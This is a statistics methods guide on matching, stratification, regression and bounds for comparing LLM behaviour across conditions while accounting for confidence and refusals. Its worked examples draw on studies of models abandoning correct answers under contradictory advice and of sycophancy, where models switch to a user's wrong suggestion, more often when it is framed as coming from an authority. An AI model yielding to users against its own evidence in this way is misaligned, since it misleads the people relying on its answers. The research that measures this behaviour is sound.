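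The second prompt varied in three ways. It either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It included advice that agreed with the first answer, included advice that contradicted it, or replaced the advice with "xx". It also stated the adviser's accuracy, at one of six levels from 50% to 100%. The researchers ran each of 2,000 questions in all 36 resulting conditions.

The researchers can hide the first answer only because the model has no memory between calls. They have a record of that answer and the model's confidence in it, which the model can't access. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

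| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Almost 0% | 0% |
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Contradicts | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is calculated from the averages and was not itself published. It is a useful reference point because the model in that condition received no new information and could not see its first answer. The software sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so some would have changed by chance. For example, a model that gives its first answer a raw probability of 0.8 will choose the other one in 20% of new samples. Changes therefore become rarer as confidence rises even without advice, and only changes beyond the rate expected without advice are evidence that the model responded to it.

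The comparison between hidden and shown answers needs no adjustment for confidence. Both conditions use the same questions and first answers, so baseline confidence is identical on average. Further experiments ruled out some other explanations. If Gemma had been copying whatever answer it saw, it should also have kept wrong ones, but on a trivial task it changed 74.5% of the answers that the researchers had replaced with wrong ones, compared with 8.8% of its own correct answers.

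The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the answers it saw and 31.3% of those it didn't see, which is not a significant difference. Showing an answer seems to matter because the model treats it as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models have a similar preference for their own answers, which raised confidence by up to 26%. Experiments that compare conditions should therefore show the first answer in all of them or in none.

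Baseline confidence was more informative about which answers changed. For this analysis, Kumaran and colleagues used 10,000 questions per condition and looked at contradictory advice with the first answer hidden. The proportion of answers that changed stayed near its maximum until confidence reached a certain level, then fell steeply as confidence rose further. An S-shaped curve explained 96% of the variance in this proportion, compared with 69% for a straight line.

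The drop was much steeper than for abstention. If the maximum was close to 100%, 0.1 more confidence around the midpoint of the curve reduced the rate of change by roughly 29 to 43 percentage points, depending on the adviser's accuracy. A straight-line regression would underestimate the effect of confidence in this range and overestimate it elsewhere. Plotting the outcome against confidence in narrow bins before choosing an equation would show that the relationship is curved.

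Researchers can compare the position of the drop with a rational standard based on Bayes' rule. Contradictory advice from an adviser with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of the first answer by (1 − *a*)/*a*, so the two answers become equally likely when the model's initial confidence equals *a*. A rational model should therefore change its answer only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

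| Stated accuracy of adviser | Rational switching point | Confidence at which Gemma changed half its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma changed half of the answers in which it had a confidence of 0.77 after advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. Its confidence also changed by an average of 2.6 times the rational amount after contradictory advice with the first answer hidden, compared with 1.1 times after supportive advice.

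Low confidence can't explain the changes in this comparison, because the rational standard already allows for it. The remaining difference is an excessive response to contradiction. This conclusion depends on the calibration, since a model whose scaled confidence was too high would look too willing to change. The ECE is 0.09, so such errors are probably too small to explain a gap of more than 0.25.

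The study doesn't show that higher confidence itself protected answers from bad advice, because the researchers didn't vary confidence directly, and questions that differed in confidence also differed in other ways. The researchers created each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the correct latitude, so the options are 5 degrees apart for a city at 10 degrees and 25 degrees apart for one at 50 degrees. Gemma was presumably more confident when the options were far apart, but a large gap could also make bad advice look less credible. Separating these explanations would require adding the gap as a covariate or comparing only questions with the same gap.

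## How are conditions matched on confidence?

Matching controls for confidence by keeping only pairs of items, one from each condition, on which the model was about equally confident. Regression instead fits a curve through all the items. Both methods are mainly useful when the conditions contain different items.

### Pairing items

The researcher first measures baseline answer entropy or answer probability for every item, using the same prompt format in both groups, and then chooses a caliper, which is the largest difference in confidence allowed within a pair. The researcher then pairs items across the groups, drops those without a partner and checks whether the remaining groups have similar confidence. Researchers should do all this before looking at the outcomes, so that nobody can pick the pairs that give the preferred result.

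Suppose a model answers six geography questions and six medical questions, each with two options, and the caliper is 0.03. As in the earlier example, an objection lowers the original answer's logit by 1 relative to the other answer's, whatever the topic. The model always gives its most likely answer, so it changes its answer if its baseline confidence was below 0.73.

| Geography | Answer changes | Medicine | Answer changes | Result |
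|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | No | – | – | Dropped |
| 0.95 | No | – | – | Dropped |
| 0.92 | No | 0.90 | No | Paired |
| 0.84 | No | 0.85 | No | Paired |
| 0.76 | No | 0.75 | No | Paired |
| 0.65 | Yes | 0.66 | Yes | Paired |
| – | – | 0.58 | Yes | Dropped |
| – | – | 0.52 | Yes | Dropped |

Before matching, the model changes one of its six geography answers and three of its six medical answers. In the four matched pairs, it changes one of the four answers in each topic. Matching correctly removes the difference, since topic has no effect in this example.

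The usual balance check is the standardised difference, which divides the gap between the group means by the typical standard deviation within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}$$

Before matching, average confidence is 0.85 for geography and 0.71 for medicine, so *d* is 1.00. After matching, the averages are 0.7925 and 0.79, and *d* is 0.02. Both calculations use the standard deviations from before matching, so *d* changes only if the gap between the means does. Researchers often treat a *d* below 0.1 as good balance. A significance test is a poor substitute because dropping items makes a gap of the same size harder to detect.

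Groups with the same mean confidence can still be unbalanced. For example, the model's confidence might be 0.8 on every question in one group, but 0.6 on half the questions and 1.0 on the other half in a second group. Both means are 0.8, but the second group contains many more answers that an objection could change. Researchers should therefore also compare the spread of confidence, or plot both distributions.

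The right caliper depends on how strongly confidence affects the outcome. In the earlier experiment, a 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the rate at which the model changed its mind by up to about 43 percentage points. At that slope, a caliper of 0.03 could leave a false difference of about 13 points if the same group were more confident by the full 0.03 in every pair.

A fixed caliper in probability also allows larger differences in log-odds near 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 0.12 to the log-odds, while going from 0.96 to 0.99 adds 1.4. If the outcome depends on log-odds, as it does in the example, matching on log-odds is better.

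The order of pairing can also affect how many questions are kept. Suppose two geography questions have confidences of 0.80 and 0.84, and two medical questions have 0.81 and 0.78. If the researcher first pairs 0.80 with 0.81, the closest medical confidence, the other two questions are 0.06 apart, which is too far to match, and both drop out. Pairing 0.80 with 0.78 and 0.84 with 0.81 keeps all four. Optimal matching software avoids such losses by comparing all possible sets of pairs.

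### What dropping items changes

The matched result in the example applies only to questions with a confidence between 0.65 and 0.92. Matching removed the geography questions on which the model was surest and the medical questions on which it was least sure, so the four pairs can't be used to estimate how the topic affects answers with a confidence of 0.97 or 0.52.

This matters when the topic's effect varies with confidence. In the earlier example with an interaction, the topic made no difference at a confidence of 0.5 and a large difference at 0.95, so pairs from the lower part of that range would suggest that the topic hardly matters.

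The remaining items can also be unusual for their group. A confidence of 0.65 is low for a geography question in this set, and 0.90 is high for a medical one, so the pairs compare some of the hardest geography questions with some of the easiest medical ones. (If the confidence measure is noisy, such items may also be less similar than they look.)

A researcher who wants to know about medical questions in general can match with replacement, so that several medical questions can share a geography partner. This keeps more medical questions but makes the result depend heavily on a few geography questions. It wouldn't help here with the medical questions at 0.58 and 0.52, because no geography question is close to them in confidence. A paper that uses matching should report how many items it dropped from each group and how confident the model was on them.

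### Matched beliefs under challenge

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses matching to test whether two beliefs with the same probability can differ in how easily they change. Its example is a model that gives similar probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief about Oslo is more fragile because it conflicts with another claim the model treats as plausible.

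One study tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. It estimated the probability of each belief with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe gives the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither, and a statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most likely of the three.

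They then put each belief after every other statement that the model believed or was undecided about, in the form "Given *x*, *P*", and used a second probe to estimate the probability of the combination. A belief's stability is the share of these statements after which its probability stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of any belief in that model and domain.

For the behavioural test, the model judged each statement true or false and then faced three challenges, such as "Are you sure about that?". After each challenge, the researchers measured the probability of the model's original answer, and they averaged the size of the three changes. Rises and falls both count, so a large average change doesn't necessarily mean that the model yielded to the challenges.

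Dies and colleagues paired beliefs by their probability, maximising the number of pairs and then minimising the total difference in probability. Both beliefs in a pair also had to face the challenges in the same order. The researchers checked which belief in each pair was more stable only after forming the pairs. Because they didn't start with two separate groups, they could find a close match for almost any belief. They kept at least 87% of the beliefs in every combination of model and domain, although they dropped pairs with equal stability and pairs in which the model's first answer contradicted the probe. So the study mostly avoids answering a narrower question than intended.

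In each of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the two beliefs in a pair differed in probability by an average of at most 0.0055, while their stability differed by an average of 0.07 to 0.30. The less stable belief moved more for 10 of the 12 models in each domain, or 30 combinations in total.

| Domain | Models in which the less stable belief moved more | Median extra movement |
|---|---|---|
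| City locations | 10 of 12 | 0.011 |
| Medical indications | 10 of 12 | 0.026 |
| Word definitions | 10 of 12 | 0.022 |

The effects are small, and most are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11 and was entirely below zero in one. If stability had no effect, only about one of the 36 intervals would be entirely above zero by chance, so 11 is good evidence that stability matters for some models. The 83.3% figure is harder to interpret because the 36 results are not independent. The models judged the same sets of statements, and several belong to the same family.

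Dies and colleagues report the average size of the difference in probability but not its direction. Stability tends to rise with probability, so the more stable belief in a pair could usually be slightly more probable. A gap of 0.005 would hardly matter near 0.5, but between 0.990 and 0.995 it is 0.7 in log-odds. A standardised difference between the more stable and less stable beliefs would show whether this was a problem.

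A more serious problem is that the researchers matched beliefs only on the probe's probability and the order of the challenges, but measured movement in the model's output probabilities. Two beliefs with the same probe probability can start with different output probabilities for the chosen answer, such as 0.99 and 0.70. The second would probably move more when challenged, whatever its stability. The result therefore doesn't show that stability predicts movement among answers with equal token probabilities. The researchers recorded the initial output probability, so they could match on it too.

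### Comparing certain and uncertain answers

Stratification is a coarser form of matching, in which the researcher divides the items into bands of baseline confidence and compares the conditions within each band. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used two bands to study why models give way to users. Researchers often attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The paper argues that a model may also give way because it doesn't know the answer.

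MUSE measures a model's answer entropy by repeatedly asking it the same ten-option question at a temperature of 1. The experiments used 100 samples per question for six open-weights models and 50 for GPT-5.4, on two sets of medical questions and two sets on economics and business. Each question was then reduced to the correct answer and three random wrong ones, and the model chose among these four. In the next turn, the model received a suggestion of another wrong answer and had to decide between it and its original choice.

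They call switching "pure sycophancy" if the model had given the same answer in every sample (zero measured entropy), and "uncertainty-driven conformity" if its answers had varied. The table gives the switch rates for the economics questions.

| Model | All questions | Zero entropy | Entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 19.8% | 13.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4% | 11.8% | 29.1% |
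| Granite 4.1 30B | 8.3% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.7% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7.8% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 21.9% |

Every model switched more often when its earlier answers had varied, and this held in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The average increase was 27.5 points for economics, 13.7 for business and 10.6 for each medical set.

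Llama's 77.2% switch rate is based on few questions. The three percentages in its row imply that only about 4% of the 844 questions, or roughly 35, had entropy above zero, so the 95% interval for the switch rate is about 60% to 90%. The uncertain group is also small for Gemma and GPT-5.4, at around 30 questions each.

Guo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore uncertainty overestimate sycophancy, but by their own measure the overestimate is small. Averaged over the seven models, removing the uncertain questions lowers the switch rate by 2 to 3 percentage points in each set, for example from 31.3% to 29.0% for medical diagnosis. Most of the switching happened on questions they classed as certain.

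Stratified results also allow a fairer comparison between topics. Llama switched on 13.3% of business questions and 9.9% of economics questions, but about 7.6% of the business questions were uncertain, compared with 4.1% in economics. A researcher can adjust for this difference by calculating both rates for the same share of uncertain questions. Llama switched on 10.0% of the certain business questions and 53.6% of the uncertain ones, so its overall business rate would be about 11.8% if only 4.1% of those questions were uncertain, as in economics.

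| Share of uncertain questions | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 18.7% |

The gap shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.4 if 6% of the questions are uncertain, and it reverses if 20% are. The adjusted difference depends on the mix of questions, so a researcher should report the separate rates and justify the mix used to combine them. The upper band is also wide, since the entropy of a ten-option question can be as high as 3.3 bits, so two topics in that band may still differ greatly in uncertainty.

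### Was the model really certain?

By the rule of three, a model that gives 100 identical answers may still have up to a 3% chance of giving another, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.19 bits. For GPT-5.4, which has 50 samples, the limit is about 0.32 bits. If the chance of another answer is 1%, a question has a 63% chance of being placed in the uncertain group with 100 samples and a 39% chance with 50. The boundary between the groups therefore depends partly on chance and differs for GPT-5.4.

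This objection doesn't seriously weaken the finding, because 97% is still high confidence. By the rational standard described earlier, a model that is 97% confident should defer only to an adviser who is right more than 97% of the time, and the user in MUSE's main test gave no reason to think they were that reliable.

A more important weakness is that the researchers measured entropy with ten options but tested the model with four. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in all 100 samples. The reduced question contains three of the nine wrong answers, so there is a one in three chance that it includes the model's answer. There is a one in nine chance that the model's answer is the new option, and a five in nine chance that it is missing. If it is missing, the model has to choose among answers it never gave in the samples, and it may not strongly favour any of them.

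If the preferred answer is the new option, the model looks sycophantic when it merely returns to what it said 100 times. This may have affected one of the paper's other tests, in which the new option was the wrong answer that the model had chosen most often. Switching under certainty became more common. But when a model had answered correctly every time, all the wrong answers had a count of zero, so this option was no more plausible than a random one. When it had given the same wrong answer every time, the new option was that answer. If the entropies come from the ten-option questions, the increase is therefore probably due to models returning to their own confident errors. (The paper also plots entropy separately for each reduced set of options, so it may have used those values in this test.)

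The problem should be worse for harder questions, since models are more often wrong on them. It may partly explain why switching under certainty averaged 29.0% for medical diagnosis but 10.1% for economics. Sampling answers to the four-option question after reducing it would give a better baseline. The model's choice between its original answer and the new option, without a user's suggestion, would be an even closer baseline.

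Guo and colleagues provide better evidence of deference to users by comparing wordings. They kept the question and the new option the same but presented the option neutrally, as the user's own belief, or as the view of an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. For Mistral and Qwen, the more authoritative wordings raised the switch rate even on questions with zero entropy. A mistake in measuring baseline confidence can't explain this, because the same questions appear with every wording.

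### Splitting reasoning by entropy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also stratified by entropy, in their study of small models trained to reason. They wanted to know whether it helps a model to abandon one approach and try another partway through its reasoning. For each type of problem, they compared the 20% of responses with the highest average token entropy with the remaining 80%. The table shows how much less accurate responses with such a change were than those without one on MATH-500, in percentage points.

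| Model | Highest-entropy 20% | Remaining 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9 | 14.2 |

Changing approach was associated with lower accuracy in both groups, but the gap was smaller when entropy was high. This could be partly because accuracy in the high-entropy group was already lower and had less room to fall. However, a logistic regression for the smallest model, which compares log-odds and accounts for the problem, gave a similar pattern, with a coefficient of −1.14 in the low-entropy group and a non-significant −0.28 in the high-entropy group.

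The split doesn't control for the model's uncertainty before it changed approach, because the researchers averaged entropy over the whole response, including the text after the change. Changing approach may therefore have moved some responses from one group to the other. Measuring entropy only up to the change would avoid this, though responses without a change would need a comparable cut-off point.

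Their experiment with prompted reconsideration has a proper baseline because it measures entropy in the model's first response, before the prompt to reconsider. In a follow-up with three wordings of that prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. This analysis controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was correct. The 8.4-point gain on MATH-500 mentioned earlier is an average over all responses, not only the uncertain ones. The effect of prompting also depends on the model. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by 6.0 points but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B by 4.2.

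An uncertain model might also correct some wrong answers on a second attempt, even without being told to reconsider. To isolate the effect of that instruction, the experiment would need a condition where the model tries again without it.

### Controls that change entropy by the same amount

Matching items at baseline doesn't help if the manipulation makes the model less certain. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to make it defer to users, and the model then changes more answers. The vector may have increased deference, or it may have disrupted the model and made all its answers more random.

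An entropy-matched control can separate these explanations. The researcher chooses a comparison intervention that shouldn't affect deference, such as a random vector or a higher temperature, and adjusts its strength on practice questions until it changes average answer entropy as much as the intervention under test does. The researcher then checks that the entropy changes still match on new questions, and compares the model's behaviour under the two interventions.

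For example, a model might give answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1. The deference vector lowers A to 0.3. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers A only to 0.7, but the entropy is the same in both cases.

| Condition | Probability of A | Probability of B | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Higher temperature | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Deference vector | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

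The vector raises the probability of B by 60 percentage points, and the control raises it by 20. Both reduce the model's certainty by the same amount, so a general loss of certainty can't explain the 40-point difference. The vector therefore favours B in particular.

The entropy changes should match on individual questions as well as on average. A random vector might leave entropy unchanged on most questions but make the model guess on a few, while the deference vector raises entropy slightly on all of them, and the averages could still be identical. Setting the temperature separately for each question avoids this, but it requires access to the answer probabilities.

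*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tested whether language models choose actions based on the relevant information in their records, such as a veto. It used a related control, which drew actions at random with the same frequencies as in the main condition. The main condition was more accurate than the control in 236 of 240 combinations of model, prompt structure and task type, by an average of 59 percentage points.

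The result shows that the models did not score well just by choosing common actions more often. But matching overall frequencies doesn't match uncertainty on each task. A model that is always certain and uses six actions equally often has zero entropy on every task, while a control that draws from the same frequencies has 2.6 bits on each. Jia acknowledges that the larger attempts to match entropy and computation did not match them strictly. A small test with Qwen2.5-1.5B did match the number of tokens exactly, and the model was 90.0% accurate with the relevant information and 32.5% without it.

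### Matching or regression?

The main advantage of matching is that it assumes no particular relationship between confidence and the outcome. In the example with twelve questions, the chance of a changed answer drops suddenly at a confidence of 0.73. A straight-line regression on all twelve questions estimates that the model changes medical answers 8 points less often than geography answers at the same confidence. The topic has no effect, so this difference comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a sudden drop. The four matched pairs give the correct difference of zero.

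A more flexible curve can reduce this error. Dies and colleagues used one to predict stability from belief probability, and it did better than a straight line, especially for statements about cities. In the median model, probability explained 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the domain. The unexplained variation was correlated across models, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. This could reflect real differences in stability or features of the statements, such as how well known a city is. Matching on probability doesn't remove such differences either.

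Regression uses more of the data than matching. In the example, regression kept all twelve questions, while matching dropped four. Regression also works better with several covariates. If a randomly chosen partner has a 20% chance of being close enough on each of three independent covariates, it has only a 0.8% chance of being close enough on all three. A researcher could also combine the two methods by matching exactly on a few essential features, such as the number of answer options, matching closely on confidence, and using regression to adjust for question length and other covariates.

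Matching and regression can also be combined to control for confidence itself. Matching first removes items that have no comparable item in the other group, and a regression on the remaining pairs then corrects for the small differences within them. The analysis needs to keep track of which items are paired. Dies and colleagues did this by resampling whole pairs to compute their confidence intervals.

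## How should refusals be handled when conditions are compared?

Researchers often drop refused trials before comparing two conditions, because a refusal contains no answer to score. Dropping them can create a difference between the conditions even when none of the model's answers has changed. Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It gets all 60 easy ones and half of the 40 hard ones right, so its accuracy is 80%. In a second condition, perhaps with a prompt that urges caution, it refuses 30 of the hard questions and answers the rest exactly as before.

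| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Second | 65 | 5 | 30 | 93% |

Accuracy rises by 13 points only because the second average includes fewer hard questions. Statisticians call this sample selection, because the manipulation affects which outcomes the researcher sees. Counting refusals as wrong answers produces the opposite error, since accuracy then falls to 65% even though the model's answers are no worse than before. The 65% figure is still the right measure of how often a user gets a correct answer.

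Selection affects other outcomes too. If the model gives way to an objection on half of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, it gives way on 20% of questions in the first condition and on 7% of the answered questions in the second. The cautious prompt would seem to make the model more resistant to pressure, but it only removed hard questions, where the model gives way more often.

### How rescaling hides refusals

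Answer entropy can hide refusals because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one. For example, if a model either answers A or B or opens with a refusal, answer entropy depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B and leaves out the probability of a refusal.

| Condition | A | B | Refusal | Valid mass | A after rescaling | Answer entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
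| First | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Two conditions can have the same answer entropy even if the model would decline one time in ten in the first and nine times in ten in the second. Comparing valid mass, the total probability on the permitted answers, reveals the difference. Reading a few full replies usually shows whether the missing probability belongs to refusals or to ordinary openings such as "The".

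Rescaling has one advantage over dropping refused samples. It gives full weight to questions that the model refuses only some of the time. Suppose that in the second condition the model has a 75% chance of refusing each hard question, instead of always refusing the same 30. A researcher who samples one reply per question and drops the refusals will again get about 65 correct answers out of 70. A researcher who rescales the probabilities within each question and then averages over all 100 questions gets 80% in both conditions. This is the correct result for the answers, but it doesn't measure the refusals.

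The advantage disappears if the researcher excludes questions with a valid mass below some cut-off, since most of those will be hard. But if they are kept, their rescaled probabilities are unreliable when valid mass is very low. For example, if valid mass is 0.01, a probability of 0.005 that the model starts an ordinary sentence with the word "A" makes up half of the total.

Researchers sometimes rescale human survey data in the same way. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares people's survey answers with answers that language models gave when simulating people of various backgrounds. The models could choose only substantive options, so the researchers removed "Don't know" and "Refused" from the human data and rescaled the rest to make the two distributions comparable. But after this rescaling, a question on which 35% agree, 35% disagree and 30% decline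 looks the same as one that everybody answers and on which opinion is evenly split. The paper leaves adding an explicit option to abstain to future work.

### Question format and refusals

The format of a question can affect whether a model refuses it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gave two models with 8 billion parameters the same questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they often refused in open-ended form. Multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not a model tended to refuse the open-ended version.

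The researchers measured the two refusal rates differently. For open-ended questions, they sampled eight or ten replies and searched them for refusal phrases. For multiple-choice questions, they counted a refusal only if the most likely first token was not one of the four letters, so a model with a 40% chance of refusing could count as never refusing. This counting rule doesn't explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B, however, because its probability of opening with the usual refusal token was also below 1% in multiple-choice form.

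Two small models and one benchmark are a narrow basis for a general claim. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite Gringras (2026), who found that safety scores on other benchmarks shifted by 5 to 20 percentage points between the two formats.

A multiple-choice condition and an open-ended one may end up covering different questions, because the model may refuse different questions in each format. Baseline refusal probability therefore needs to be measured in the format that the experiment uses. A model that refuses nothing in a multiple-choice dataset may still refuse the same questions in ordinary conversation.

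### Methods for comparing conditions with refusals

The table shows the conclusions about accuracy that several methods would lead to in the 100-question example, where the true change in the model's answers is zero.

| Method | Estimated change in accuracy | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping refused trials | +13 points | 100 in one condition, 70 in the other |
| Adjusting for baseline refusal mass | 0 | All 100 |
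| Keeping questions answered in both conditions | 0 | 70 |
| Worst-case bounds | −15 to +15 points | All 100 |
| Lee bounds | −7 to +21 points | The 70 that the model would answer in both |

Whichever method they choose, researchers can also report the refusal rate as a separate outcome. Here it rises from 0% to 30%. Reporting it requires no assumption about what the model would have answered, but the rate depends on how the judge defines a refusal.

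Sometimes the refusal rate is an important finding that an analysis of the answers alone would miss. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked language models political survey questions after giving them a short biography of the user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions when the user was conservative, 16.2% when the user was liberal and 11.9% when the user was politically neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% for conservatives and 3.1% for liberals.

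#### Adjusting for baseline refusal mass

A researcher can also use refusal mass from a baseline measurement as a covariate or matching variable. Suppose that in the first condition the model answers every question, but gives refusal openings a probability of 0.001 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Refusal mass then separates the two groups. If accuracy in both conditions is 100% on the questions with low refusal mass and 50% on the rest, weighting the groups 60 to 40 gives an overall accuracy of 80% in both conditions.

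The adjustment works only if, among questions with the same baseline refusal mass, the model would do equally well on those it refuses and those it answers. Suppose that in the second condition the model instead refused all 20 hard questions it would get wrong and 10 it would get right. The 10 remaining answers would all be correct, so accuracy on hard questions would appear to rise from 50% to 100% even after adjustment. The adjustment also has to use refusal mass from the baseline, because the manipulation changes it in the second condition.

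Good published examples of refusal probability used as a control are hard to find. It usually serves as an outcome, as in *Framing the Narrative*, or as a detector of harmful prompts, as in Hu and colleagues' work on toxicity. Studies by Ackerman and by Kumaran and colleagues predicted whether a model would delegate or abstain, but they used the model's confidence in its answer as the baseline measure.

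#### Keeping only questions answered in every condition

If each question appears in both conditions, the researcher can compare accuracy on only the 70 that the model answered both times. The model gets 65 of them right in each condition, so the false improvement disappears.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used this approach to check how much a user's stated ideology shifts a model's political answers. On a five-point scale, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.615 points when the researchers used every answer. The gap was 0.579 points when they kept only the 79% of combinations of question and user profile that the model had answered for both ideologies. Refusals therefore had little effect on the estimate for those combinations.

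Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and ratings were missing more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). Most of the unusable responses discussed the issue without giving a rating. Keeping only matched combinations reduced the gap from 1.06 to 0.90 points. Matching could not resolve the problem, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded the model from their analysis of biographies.

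Restricting the data this way also discards more questions as the number of conditions grows. If a model refuses 5% of questions in each of ten conditions, and its refusals are independent across conditions, about 60% of the questions have an answer in all ten.

#### Principal stratification

Keeping only the questions that the model answered in both conditions is a simple case of principal stratification, a framework that Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. It assumes that each person in a medical trial has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, although only one occurs. It then groups people by what would happen to them under each treatment.

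*Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* applies this to patients who may receive a feeding tube. The outcome can't be measured in patients who have died, and the tube may affect who survives. The paper therefore defines four groups by whether a patient would be alive with the tube and without it, and compares outcomes among those who would be alive either way. With refusals in place of deaths, the example has these groups:

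| Answers in first condition | Answers in second condition | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 easy, 10 hard |
| Yes | No | 30 hard |
| No | Yes | None |
| No | No | None |

*Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* gives the effect within a group *s* as

$$\tau(s) = E[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=s\,]$$

Here *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are a question's outcomes in the first and second conditions, and *S* is the group the question belongs to. For the 70 questions in the top row, the effect is 65/70 − 65/70, or zero. A question's group depends on what would happen in both conditions, so switching the question from one condition to the other can't change its group. A difference within a group therefore counts as a causal effect, but the difference between 80% and 93% doesn't.

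Medical researchers usually can't tell which group a patient belongs to, because each patient gets only one treatment. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the effect applies to an unknown set of people that may be very small or even empty, and that estimating it requires assumptions no experiment could disprove.

Language models make this easier because a researcher can run every question in both conditions and list the ones the model answers in both. But refusals are partly random. If a model has a 50% chance of refusing a question in each condition, a single run in each is equally likely to place it in any of the four groups. Running each question several times reduces the effect of this randomness. The researcher can then keep the questions the model answers in, say, at least nine out of ten runs in each condition, and report how many others were dropped.

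#### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds show how much the refused questions could matter. If the model had answered all 30 refused questions incorrectly, its accuracy in the second condition would be 65%, and if it had answered them all correctly, it would be 95%. The change from 80% therefore lies between −15 and +15 points. These bounds assume only that the outcome has a lowest and highest possible value. The interval's width equals the distance between those two values multiplied by the sum of the two conditions' refusal rates, so the bounds quickly become uninformative as refusals increase.

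For Claude Haiku 5.5, the worst-case range for the gap between liberal and conservative users runs from −0.045 to 1.146 points. On a five-point scale, the possible values of a missing answer span four points, so a range this wide implies that about 15% of answers were missing, averaged across the two groups. The range just includes zero, but the gap would be zero only if almost every missing answer took the most unfavourable value.

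Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tried less extreme assumptions. Treating every missing answer as neutral gave a gap of 0.551. They had also rerun refused prompts, and the answers they recovered had a gap of 0.472. Because the model had at first declined these prompts, the recovered answers probably resemble the missing ones more closely than the rest of the data do. For GPT-6 Luna, which answered nearly everything, the worst-case range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

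#### Lee bounds

When each condition contains different questions, the researcher can't identify the ones that the model would answer in both conditions. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) develops a method for a similar problem in labour economics. Lee studied whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised participants' wages. Only employed people have wages, and the programme also affected who was employed, so comparing the average wages of employed people could mislead even though the study assigned people at random.

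To apply the method to refusals, suppose a researcher randomly assigns 100 questions to each condition and gets the same totals as before. The method assumes that the second condition can only make the model refuse more questions and never leads it to answer one that it would otherwise refuse. The 100 answers in the first condition then include 30 to questions that the model would have refused in the second. Nobody knows which 30, so the researcher removes them in the two most extreme ways:

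| Answers removed from first condition | Accuracy on the other 70 | Change to 93% in second condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 correct | 71% | +21 points |
| 20 wrong, 10 correct | 100% | −7 points |

The true change, zero, lies between these limits. The interval is nearly as wide as the worst-case interval because accuracy already has a narrow range and only one condition has refusals.

Baseline information can narrow the bounds. If the researcher knows which questions are easy and which are hard, the bounds can be calculated separately for each group. The model answers every easy question correctly in both conditions, so the change for that group is zero. For the hard questions, the first condition has 40 answers and the second has 10. Removing 30 of the 40 could leave ten wrong answers or ten right ones, so the change lies between −50 and +50 points. Only 10 of the 70 remaining questions are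 hard, so the overall change is between about −7 and +7 points. Baseline refusal mass or answer entropy could be used to form such groups, and the conclusion would not depend on assuming that refused questions resemble answered ones.

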